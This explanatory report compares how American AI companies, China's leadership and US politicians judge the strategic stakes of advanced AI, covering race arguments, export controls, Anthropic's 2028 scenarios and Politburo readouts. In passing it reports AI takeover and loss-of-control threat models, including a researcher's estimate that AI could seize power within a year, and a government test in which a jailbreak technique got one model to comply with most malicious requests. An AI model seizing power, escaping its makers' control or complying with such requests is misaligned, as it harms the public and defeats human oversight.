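# How AI companies, China's leaders and American politicians see the strategic stakes of advanced AI

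## What is being compared, and how leaders' beliefs can be inferred

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become central to the rivalry between the United States and China. Both governments want the wealth and military strength it may bring, and a few American companies build the most capable systems. Decision-makers disagree about what kind of contest this is. Some expect AI to outperform the best humans at nearly everything within a few years, and think whoever builds such systems first may determine the balance of power for a long time. Others expect a large new industry in which one country does somewhat better than the other. What leaders believe about this affects how much they spend, what technology they let a rival buy and how much risk they will accept.

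Three groups make most of the decisions. The first is the leading American AI companies. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. These companies count as powers in their own right, and not merely as contractors, because of their money. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies also hold most of the knowledge about what the newest models can and cannot do.

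The relevant people in China are Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary; the Politburo, its top committee of about two dozen members; and officials in the central ministries that turn their decisions into plans. The interests of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek do not always match the state's, as Segal notes. The Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private effort towards it, so the Politburo's ambitions cannot be inferred from those of a company's founder.

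American politicians are the least unified of the three groups. The Trump administration includes the president, White House advisers and departments with different jobs, such as the Commerce Department, which runs export controls, and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The 535 voting members of Congress don't share a single view.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human, though definitions vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lets each contributor choose a definition. It reports that most definitions describe a system that can perform a wide range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. When two executives promise AGI by 2027, one may mean software that can do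 most office work and the other a machine that can outthink every living scientist.

In some settings the term "AGI" means almost nothing. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examines "Way to AGI", a Chinese online community that claims eight million members. Of the 129 foreign sources that its wiki recommends, only three deal explicitly with AGI, and much of the rest concerns investment and ways to make money from chatbots. Qian suggests asking "what do you mean by AGI, and who do you mean by China?" before asking whether China is "AGI-pilled", slang for expecting AGI within years and planning accordingly.

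Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and covers any AI whose impact on economies and power would match or exceed that of the industrial revolution. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which makes progress self-reinforcing. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, militarily or otherwise. Some American companies have used this idea to argue for developing AI quickly. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their makers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct.

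The remaining terms belong to industry and policy.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Frontier model | A model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached |
| Compute | The chips and data centres that train and run AI |
| Distillation | Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a follower catch up cheaply |
| Diffusion | The spread of existing AI through an economy, as opposed to building the strongest new model |
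| Export controls | Legal limits on selling technology abroad, here mainly US limits on advanced chips for China |
| AI+ initiative | China's policy of putting AI to use in every sector of the economy and government |

### An industry, or a change in what power rests on

Someone who thinks of AI as an important industry will compare it with telecoms or cars. On this view, countries compete over market share, jobs, technical standards and the supply of chips, and a country that falls behind loses money and influence but can recover. Diffusion matters at least as much as invention, since a decent model used in every factory may be worth more than the best model used in three laboratories. Segal finds hope in diffusion among what he calls the middle AI powers, including the European Union, India, Japan and the Gulf states, which cannot match American or Chinese spending.

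The other reading is that AI changes what power rests on. States have always depended on the number and skill of their people. If machines can do the work of scientists, engineers, intelligence analysts and officers, a state with more compute in effect has more of all of these, and can add to them in months. Recursive self-improvement would strengthen the effect, because the leading state's machines would also be widening its lead. Segal reports that many heads of frontier labs expect models to keep improving predictably as companies add data and computing power. On that assumption, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and transform the strategic landscape. Segal treats this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and points out that other researchers are more sceptical.

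One intermediate position is that AI might resemble electricity, which remade every economy but took decades to do so and left no single country in charge. Someone with this view can call AI transformative without expecting a point at which one country has won.

Politicians' vocabulary doesn't distinguish these positions, because "race" fits all of them. Two American analysts, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, have counted five different AI races between the United States and China. It helps to ask what the speaker thinks would happen to the loser. For example, someone who sees AI as an industry thinks selling advanced chips to a rival brings revenue and may keep the customer dependent on American products. But if they expect superintelligence soon, they think the sale gives the rival the scarcest ingredient of future power, which no ordinary profit could make up for.

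### Four questions to put to each group

A leader's view of the stakes breaks down into separate beliefs, and four questions bring them out:

- **Capability:** how capable does the actor think AI will become, and how soon?
- **Lasting power:** does the actor think that a lead would turn into durable dominance?
- **Control:** does the actor think that the makers of AI could lose control of it?
- **Cost:** what has the actor given up, or risked, because of these beliefs?

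Adding the answers into one score for how seriously somebody takes AI would be a mistake, because a low answer to one question does not settle the others. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon grants that AGI could bring a country massive economic and conventional military advantages, but doubts that it would let that country escape nuclear deterrence. A disarming first strike would have to work on the first attempt, with no realistic test beforehand, against an opponent who can use decoys, randomise movements and disconnect systems from networks. So a nuclear-armed state that lost the AI race would remain too dangerous to invade. Fearon is also seriously worried about a danger that has little to do with who is ahead, because he thinks AGI could put biological and chemical weapons within reach of small groups and could help them damage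 a society's cohesion.

Beliefs about control can change what the other beliefs imply about the value of being first. Someone who expects superintelligence soon but doubts that anyone could control it has little reason to want to build it first, since the builder might not keep the advantage. Someone who expects only modest progress, meanwhile, can still think that a lead in chips and data will compound for decades.

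Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, regardless of its actual state. If a government fears that a rival is close to a disarming strike, it may attack first, even if Fearon is right that such a strike is a fantasy.

### What leaders say

Statements are the most common evidence of what leaders believe, but each is addressed to an audience. Executives speak to investors, regulators, customers and the engineers they hope to hire. An executive who warns that a product could endanger humanity is also claiming that it is extraordinarily powerful.

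Anthropic's share prospectus, public since October 26, 2026, shows how hard such texts are to interpret. The company tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and it spends about 94 of some 300 pages on threats to the business. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, and calls the warnings the wildest in the history of such documents. By contrast, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company mentions existential risk only briefly, plays the danger down and tries to sound as normal as it can. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which gives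 some support to Mowshowitz's view that the prospectus understates the danger.

The law partly explains the length of the warnings. Investors can sue a company for hiding a risk but seldom for exaggerating one, so long warnings are weak evidence of fear. A company's description of its business plan is better evidence of what its leaders believe, because investors can hold the company to it. As Mowshowitz reads that description, Anthropic plans to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

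Politicians address voters, donors, party colleagues and foreign governments. Saying that America must beat China carries almost no political risk, whatever the speaker believes about AI. Audiences are also receptive to warnings about lost jobs. A member of Congress can take a position by sponsoring a drastic bill, knowing that it will never pass and that they won't have to live with the results.

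Chinese statements need another kind of caution. Much of what outsiders know of Xi's views on AI comes from Politburo study sessions, where the top leaders hear an expert lecture and Xi gives guidance. The Politburo has held these sessions regularly since 2002, according to *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020). Each lasts about two hours and covers a subject that the general secretary considers a priority. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the session on AI on April 25, 2025, and the newsletter ChinaTalk describes Xi's closing remarks there as one of "precious few utterances" on AI to come directly from him.

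The public gets only an edited summary of Politburo study sessions. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books* records that under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, the state news agency Xinhua published the topic, the speakers' names and a digest of the leader's remarks within a day, but no transcript and no account of what members said to each other. Officials across the country read these summaries as instructions, so analysts compare them line by line with earlier ones. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese politics, recommends reading the Politburo's economic readouts more carefully than a US Federal Reserve statement, because a changed verb or a missing phrase can signal a change of policy. Translation can also mislead, since the Chinese term for AGI can mean merely general-purpose AI.

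A readout is thus a good guide to what Xi wants officials to do but a poor guide to what he privately expects. The choice of subject is some evidence of the leadership's priorities. CSIS, a Washington think tank, regards the sessions as a sign of which issues the leadership considers important, and in January 2026 the Politburo held one on future industries. A subject's absence is weaker evidence, because a leader who feared superintelligence might see no use in telling provincial officials about it.

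### What leaders do

Leaders' conduct can help show what they believe, because leaders who don't mean what they signal have a reason to avoid actions that could hurt them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies to AI the idea of a "costly signal" from the study of diplomacy. This is a statement or act that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender fails to follow through. A government can tie its own hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can also incur costs at the outset, for example by setting up a licensing scheme. Other signals carry costs that fall due over time or that the sender can later recover.

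Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an example of a position that had documented consequences for the company. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic clearly meant its objection, but because the objection concerned surveillance and weapons, the episode reveals little about when the company expects superintelligence. The government's conduct is even harder to interpret. Segal sees the designation as an apparent attempt to punish the company,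 yet he reports that the military was using Claude, Anthropic's model, to support operations in Iran even as the Pentagon applied the label.

Spending is a less reliable guide to leaders' beliefs than it seems. A company will buy all the compute it can get whether it expects superintelligence or just expects to sell a great many subscriptions. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, which shows that the company is confident in demand but not much else. Low spending is also ambiguous, because a government that cannot buy the best chips may spend less on giant models even if it thinks they are important. According to Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025, and China had 15%.

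Competition can also force people to act against their beliefs. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. A critic can take this as proof that the company doesn't believe its own warnings, but it is equally what we would expect from people who believe them and think a less careful rival would take their place. The most informative actions make sense under only one of the beliefs in question and go against the actor's ordinary interest in money, votes or office.

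### AI at the end of 2026

Beliefs about AI go out of date quickly, so the date of a statement matters. For example, Xi spoke to the Politburo in April 2025, before anyone had seen what models could do by the end of 2026.

Mathematics gives the clearest measure. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. It confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude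 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports further checks that found no errors, including checks of a version that Anthropic staff and Claude had cut to about 76,000 lines. A full explanation for human readers is taking longer, and Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page working draft, still has thirteen steps to write up.

AI also does much of the work at the companies that make it. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), and the average engineer there was adding over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that the AI share of new code at Google reached 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn. Lines of code are a crude measure, since writing code is only part of research. A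 more relevant figure is the 26% of its AI R&D work that Anthropic says Claude "leads", reported in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). In its amended prospectus, Anthropic says it may soon reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, but that it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight.

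On November 10 the AI Futures Project published a forecast of how far this will go, and how soon. The group's widely read earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact within a decade than the industrial revolution. The new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), starts from an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI itself. From this it calculates that AI is speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

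All the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecast relies heavily on one estimate about one company, and the forecasters, who published it in a hurry, say the modelling may contain mistakes. Other reactions to METR's figures vary widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could seize power within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, as well as many sceptics.

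## The American AI companies: a technology that could decide world power

Among the heads of the leading American companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written the most about what AI will do to the balance of power. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complains that people have learned from the internet and telecoms to treat every new technology as an instrument of trade policy. He thinks AI "resets the whole game board" as nuclear weapons did, possibly even more. Other executives agree with much of his argument but disagree with him about China, chips and who should hold the technology.

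### The argument in four premises

No company has published the argument as a formal chain of reasoning, but their essays and policy papers together supply one:

1. AI will soon do most of the research that produces better AI.
2. Progress will then accelerate, so a small lead will grow.
3. Superior AI converts into military, cyber and economic superiority.
4. Rivals cannot copy the leader's systems in time.

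Anyone who accepts all four premises has reason to think that whoever leads when AI takes over AI research could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The argument depends on every one of them. Without acceleration, a six-month lead is worth only six months of ordinary progress. If intelligence doesn't convert into force, the winner gets rich but still faces armed rivals. If others can copy the leader's advances, the lead soon disappears.

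**AI doing the research.** In January 2026, Amodei thought AI might be one or two years away from building its successors on its own. By September, he was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He sees this starting to happen at every leading company. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research, which is still well short of "most", so the premise remains a forecast about the near future.

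A lead in AI can grow in two ways. First, a constant gap in time can become a larger gap in ability. Suppose a Chinese laboratory stays six months behind an American one. If AI makes research ten times as fast, those six months contain what used to be five years of progress. Second, the gap in time can widen if the leader's better models let it move faster than the follower. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns of a "runaway advantage" of this kind, which others may struggle to close.

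Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, explains how having more chips would help a company improve its AI faster. A company with more compute can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to improve its algorithms, and each improvement lets it get more out of the same chips. This cycle speeds up as models take over the experiments. Anthropic doesn't accept that clever engineering can make up for a shortage of chips, because finding clever methods also takes a lot of computing.

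Amodei describes the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the June essay he imagines 100 million of these geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence work. He suggests that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

His January essay is more specific about the means. It says AI could direct swarms of millions of armed drones, break into computer systems to read the world's communications, and advise a government on strategy as a "virtual Bismarck". Unlike the political scientist James Fearon, Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would protect the loser. AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda so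 gradually that a nuclear threat never made sense. He concedes that none of this may be feasible, but argues for precaution because the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

The companies' most concrete evidence concerns cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Anthropic reports that the model helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws. Anthropic expects similar jumps in targeting and drone coordination, and thinks a government could deploy these capabilities within weeks.

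In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little.

The last step of the argument is that rivals cannot copy the technology, and the companies don't think this is true yet. Anthropic says American models are only "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, and blames copying and smuggled chips for keeping the gap narrow. It believes rivals would be unable to copy if Washington acted, so this step is partly a request to the government. Much of Anthropic's policy work consists of making that request.

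### Where the argument came from

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that circulated widely in Washington and Silicon Valley. He wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". His main analogy was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner reasoned that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could give an equally lopsided advantage, and that a few months might be enough in a very fast take-off.

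Aschenbrenner was less sure than Anthropic is now that a shortage of chips would hold China back. He thought Chinese factories could make adequate AI chips in quantity within a few years, and that China could build power stations far faster than the United States. Above all, he expected Chinese spies to steal the leading companies' algorithms or finished models unless the companies tightened their security. He also saw a lead as a safety margin, because a country two years ahead could spend six months checking that its systems were under control, which a two-month lead would not allow. He dismissed a treaty as fanciful, because any government that took superintelligence seriously would also see what it could gain by breaking it.

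Later that year Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine and poverty. In it he proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries and gain a clear advantage, then offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's politics, mainly because nobody knows how to control AGI and whoever built it first would probably lose control of it.

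Amodei made his argument about China more definite in January 2025. In The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released a cheap model that came close to the American ones, and many commentators decided that export controls had failed. Amodei concluded the opposite. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes him as writing that the world would be unipolar, "at least temporarily", if China couldn't get millions of chips. If it could, he wrote, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses.

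### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published *2028* on May 14, 2026. The company expects transformative AI to have arrived by that year. The paper describes two possible scenarios for 2028 to show what difference policy could make, and gives no probability for either.

Both scenarios start from a large gap in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent, but says they have stayed close to American ones by getting around the rules. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers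 containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Export controls don't prevent this, because they cover the sale of chips and not remote access to them. Chinese laboratories also open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation.

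In the first scenario, Washington has closed these routes. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not get the abilities that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese companies find customers only in a few autocracies. The lead attracts allies and scientists, which extends it further, and gives Washington leverage in bargaining with Beijing over trade and AI safety.

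In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Under Beijing's AI+ policies, China's economy and armed forces have adopted these models faster than Americans have adopted theirs. Chinese hackers have got further into infrastructure around the world. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres in many poorer countries, offering cheap models that are good enough. They can spare older chips for these data centres because China meets its own needs partly with American chips.

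The paper's introduction is more alarming than its detailed scenario. The introduction has Chinese companies "even overtaking America", while in the scenario China stays slightly behind and the balance of power shifts in its favour because it makes better use of the AI it has. That is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the four-premise argument, in which having the best model is enough to decide the outcome. Anthropic seems aware of this. It ranks the intelligence of models first among four fronts, ahead of adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience, but grants that faster adoption could outweigh a deficit in intelligence. It also warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, though it uses the word itself elsewhere in the paper. It mostly promises that a lead would bring influence over rules and a stronger position in negotiations,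 not outright dominance. Yet it also describes a lead that reinforces itself, and urges Washington to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months while it can. It offers no calculation to show that closing the loopholes would produce a lead of that size.

The company has three demands:

- **Chips.** Congress and the administration should stop smuggling, restrict Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The House passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic wrote.
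- **Distillation.** Congress should make clear that harvesting a model's outputs in this way is illegal, and the government should help American companies share information about such attacks.
- **Exports.** The administration should go on promoting American chips and models abroad, so that Chinese suppliers can't get a foothold.

Anthropic also argues that an American lead is good for safety. If Chinese companies are close behind, it says, American ones will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were "neck and neck at every stage", practically nothing would hold either of them back. Anthropic is also worried about how Chinese laboratories handle risk. Only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common technique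 for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts, but expects them to go better if the United States is ahead.

Amodei argues that a stable balance of power between the United States and China would not be enough. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI would remove that limit, so each power could repress its own population indefinitely even if neither could conquer the other, which Amodei compares to the rival blocs of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He therefore calls for a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to outsiders. He would admit less democratic countries that met its standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. But he offers the Chinese Communist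 Party no role in the technology while it governs as it does now.

### How the other companies differ

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, often describes the contest in similar terms, saying that either the United States and its allies will build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments will use it to entrench themselves. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) traces this argument from a newspaper article Altman wrote in 2024 through his later appearances before Congress. The two companies disagree about how to respond.

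Altman objected to Amodei's approach in an interview with Politico in October 2026, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) condenses and translates into Chinese. He wants the United States to have the strongest models, the most compute and the soundest rules, but he rejects export controls that would reserve the benefits for Americans. In his view, officials treat AI chips like uranium-enrichment centrifuges, although a company can train a model in one country and send it to another over a cable. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because companies still need chips both to train a model and to run it, which is why Anthropic wants to control foreign data centres. But if models do travel so easily, it is harder to believe that rivals can't copy them.

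Altman told Politico that OpenAI's best unreleased model is far stronger than any Chinese company's best internal model, though he wouldn't estimate the lead in months, and he can't see everything Chinese companies keep private. He also said that many people think AGI has arrived or is very close, and that "superintelligence" is now a more accurate name for the field than "artificial intelligence". Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*, reports his complaint that policymakers haven't yet felt AI's exponential progress.

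The deepest disagreement is about who should hold the technology. Altman fears losing control of AI, but he also fears that a few companies or a single superpower will end up with all of it in the name of safety. He told Politico that some people in San Francisco want one laboratory to lock everything down and hand out the benefits, which he finds unacceptable. He would put AI in the public's hands, and *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he would accept some harm in return. It is unfair to describe Anthropic as wanting one laboratory in control, since Amodei doubts that anyone can safely entrust such systems entirely to companies or governments and wants checks on both. Still, a coalition that rations chips would leave far more people dependent on American decisions than Altman's approach would.

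At a staff meeting the same month, Altman discussed three ways to govern superintelligence. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) relays The Information's report of the meeting, which relied on two people who knew what he had said. Altman prefers the first option, an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. The second was a merger of the main laboratories. The third, which he firmly rejected, was for one company to get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. He evidently thinks such a lead is possible enough to be worth ruling out. He also told employees that OpenAI can't give up its competitive position while it waits for others to agree.

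Altman called the merger the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Hassabis has long favoured international scientific cooperation on the last steps to AGI, and he has been more cautious than Amodei in predicting when it will arrive. In spring 2025 he expected it in five to ten years. In January 2026 he told CNBC that Chinese models might be only months behind Western ones, but that Chinese companies had yet to show they could push beyond the frontier. He therefore has less reason than Amodei to treat the next two years as decisive.

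In an open letter in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that superintelligence was in sight and promised a personal version for everyone. He contrasted this with the approach of companies that want to direct it centrally to automate all valuable work. The letter focused on individuals and said little about the balance of power between states. Elon Musk of xAI has given the shortest timelines. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and by the end of 2027 at the latest. He has also predicted that China will surpass the rest of the world in AI computing because it is adding so much electricity. If he is right, the chip shortage that Anthropic's strategy depends on won't last.

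### Is this sales talk?

Each company's position on who should have AI suits its business. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and OpenAI wants everyone to have access to AI. Anthropic sells heavily to companies and governments, which care about security, and it wants the government to treat AI as a strategic asset.

Anthropic in particular stands to gain from the policies it recommends. A law against distillation would protect its products from cheap imitations. Tighter chip controls would weaken its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers, while export promotion would bring government help with foreign sales. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that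 when Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, preparing to sell shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Talk of China also gives Anthropic a reason to keep building. Amodei (2026) rules out a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The fear of Chinese competition is probably not mainly commercial. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), Amodei said in January that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese rival. He could have said nothing about Chinese competition without losing much business.

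Some of Anthropic's statements and policies are awkward for the company. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who leads its national security policy, told a Senate committee that no other frontier AI company had done this. The ban turned away customers whom competitors could then serve. Amodei lists AI companies among the actors who might seize power with AI, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI and undemocratic states with large data centres. He points out that AI companies could use their products to brainwash their customers. In June he asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models, and suggested that taxes on the relevant companies could help support people who lose their jobs to AI.

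Support for regulation is weaker evidence of sincerity than giving up customers, because a rule that burdens everyone can still favour the richest companies. His warnings about Anthropic's own power are harder to explain as marketing, because they don't encourage buyers to choose Claude and they give legislators a reason to restrain the company. His statements about China reveal the least about his motives, because the policies he believes in there would also serve Anthropic's interests.

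## The Chinese leadership: a tool of national development under Party control

Chinese leaders also expect AI to transform economies and affect the balance of power, but they write about it mainly as a means to goals the Communist Party already had, such as faster growth, independence from foreign technology and a stable society. Their view is clearest in three government plans, the readouts of two Politburo study sessions and a speech Xi Jinping gave to foreign guests. These texts date from 2017 to 2026, and the leadership's account of AI changed much less in that time than the technology did.

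### The 2017 plan and the first study session

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the earliest of these texts more than five years before ChatGPT appeared. In the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), it called AI a "strategic technology" that the leading developed countries were already competing over, and said China should build a "first-mover advantage". It set targets for three dates:

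| Year | Aim | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep up with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Make major breakthroughs in theory and lead the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That is three times the target for 2025 and more than the target for 2030. But officials can reach such targets partly by counting more companies as AI companies, and revenue is a poor guide to who leads in research.

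The State Council wanted China to become the world's main centre of AI, largely for domestic reasons. It hoped that AI would drive growth for a decade or more and help China cope with an ageing population and environmental limits. It also admitted that China lagged behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

The Party also wanted AI to help it govern. The State Council wrote that AI could forecast trouble, detect changes in "group cognition" and psychology early enough for officials to react, and so play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. The council also wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results.

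The Politburo held its first study session on AI on October 31, 2018, where Gao Wen of Peking University lectured. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the official readout as *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). Xi told the Politburo that AI has a "lead goose" effect, meaning it pulls other industries along. He described it as a way for China to gain the initiative in global competition over science and technology, and said it was already affecting the structure of international politics. He instructed officials to bring core technologies under China's own control, raise productivity throughout the economy, and use AI in schools, hospitals, elder care and policing.

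### What Xi told the Politburo in April 2025

The Politburo held its second session on AI six and a half years after the first. ChinaTalk thinks DeepSeek's cheap model, which had impressed the world a few months earlier, probably prompted it. Preparing a lecture for a session can take three months and up to three dress rehearsals, so a session planned from January would have taken place in about April. Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), contains three phrases that serve as orders to officials.

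"Self-reliance" means being able to build and run AI without anything a foreign government could withhold. Xi told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and the basic software that makes them usable, and to combine the two in a system China controls. They were to support this with taxes, intellectual property rules and government purchasing. Xi also invoked a "new whole-of-nation" approach, which stops short of central planning. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, explains in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that the state organises the effort and supplies resources but relies on the market to deliver the breakthroughs.

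"Application-oriented" means that officials should concentrate on what AI can do for the economy. Xi listed China's advantages as abundant data, a complete range of industries, many places to try AI out and a huge market. He wanted companies to lead innovation, with universities, research institutes and users working alongside them. Officials were to modernise older industries, plan computing infrastructure nationally, open up data and teach AI at every stage of education. Xi had also talked about market demand in 2018, but in 2025 Xinhua put applications in the headline. ChinaTalk takes this as a sign of more interest in spreading existing technology than in inventing new kinds. Loke goes further, concluding that Beijing thinks it can win through adoption, without racing to AGI.

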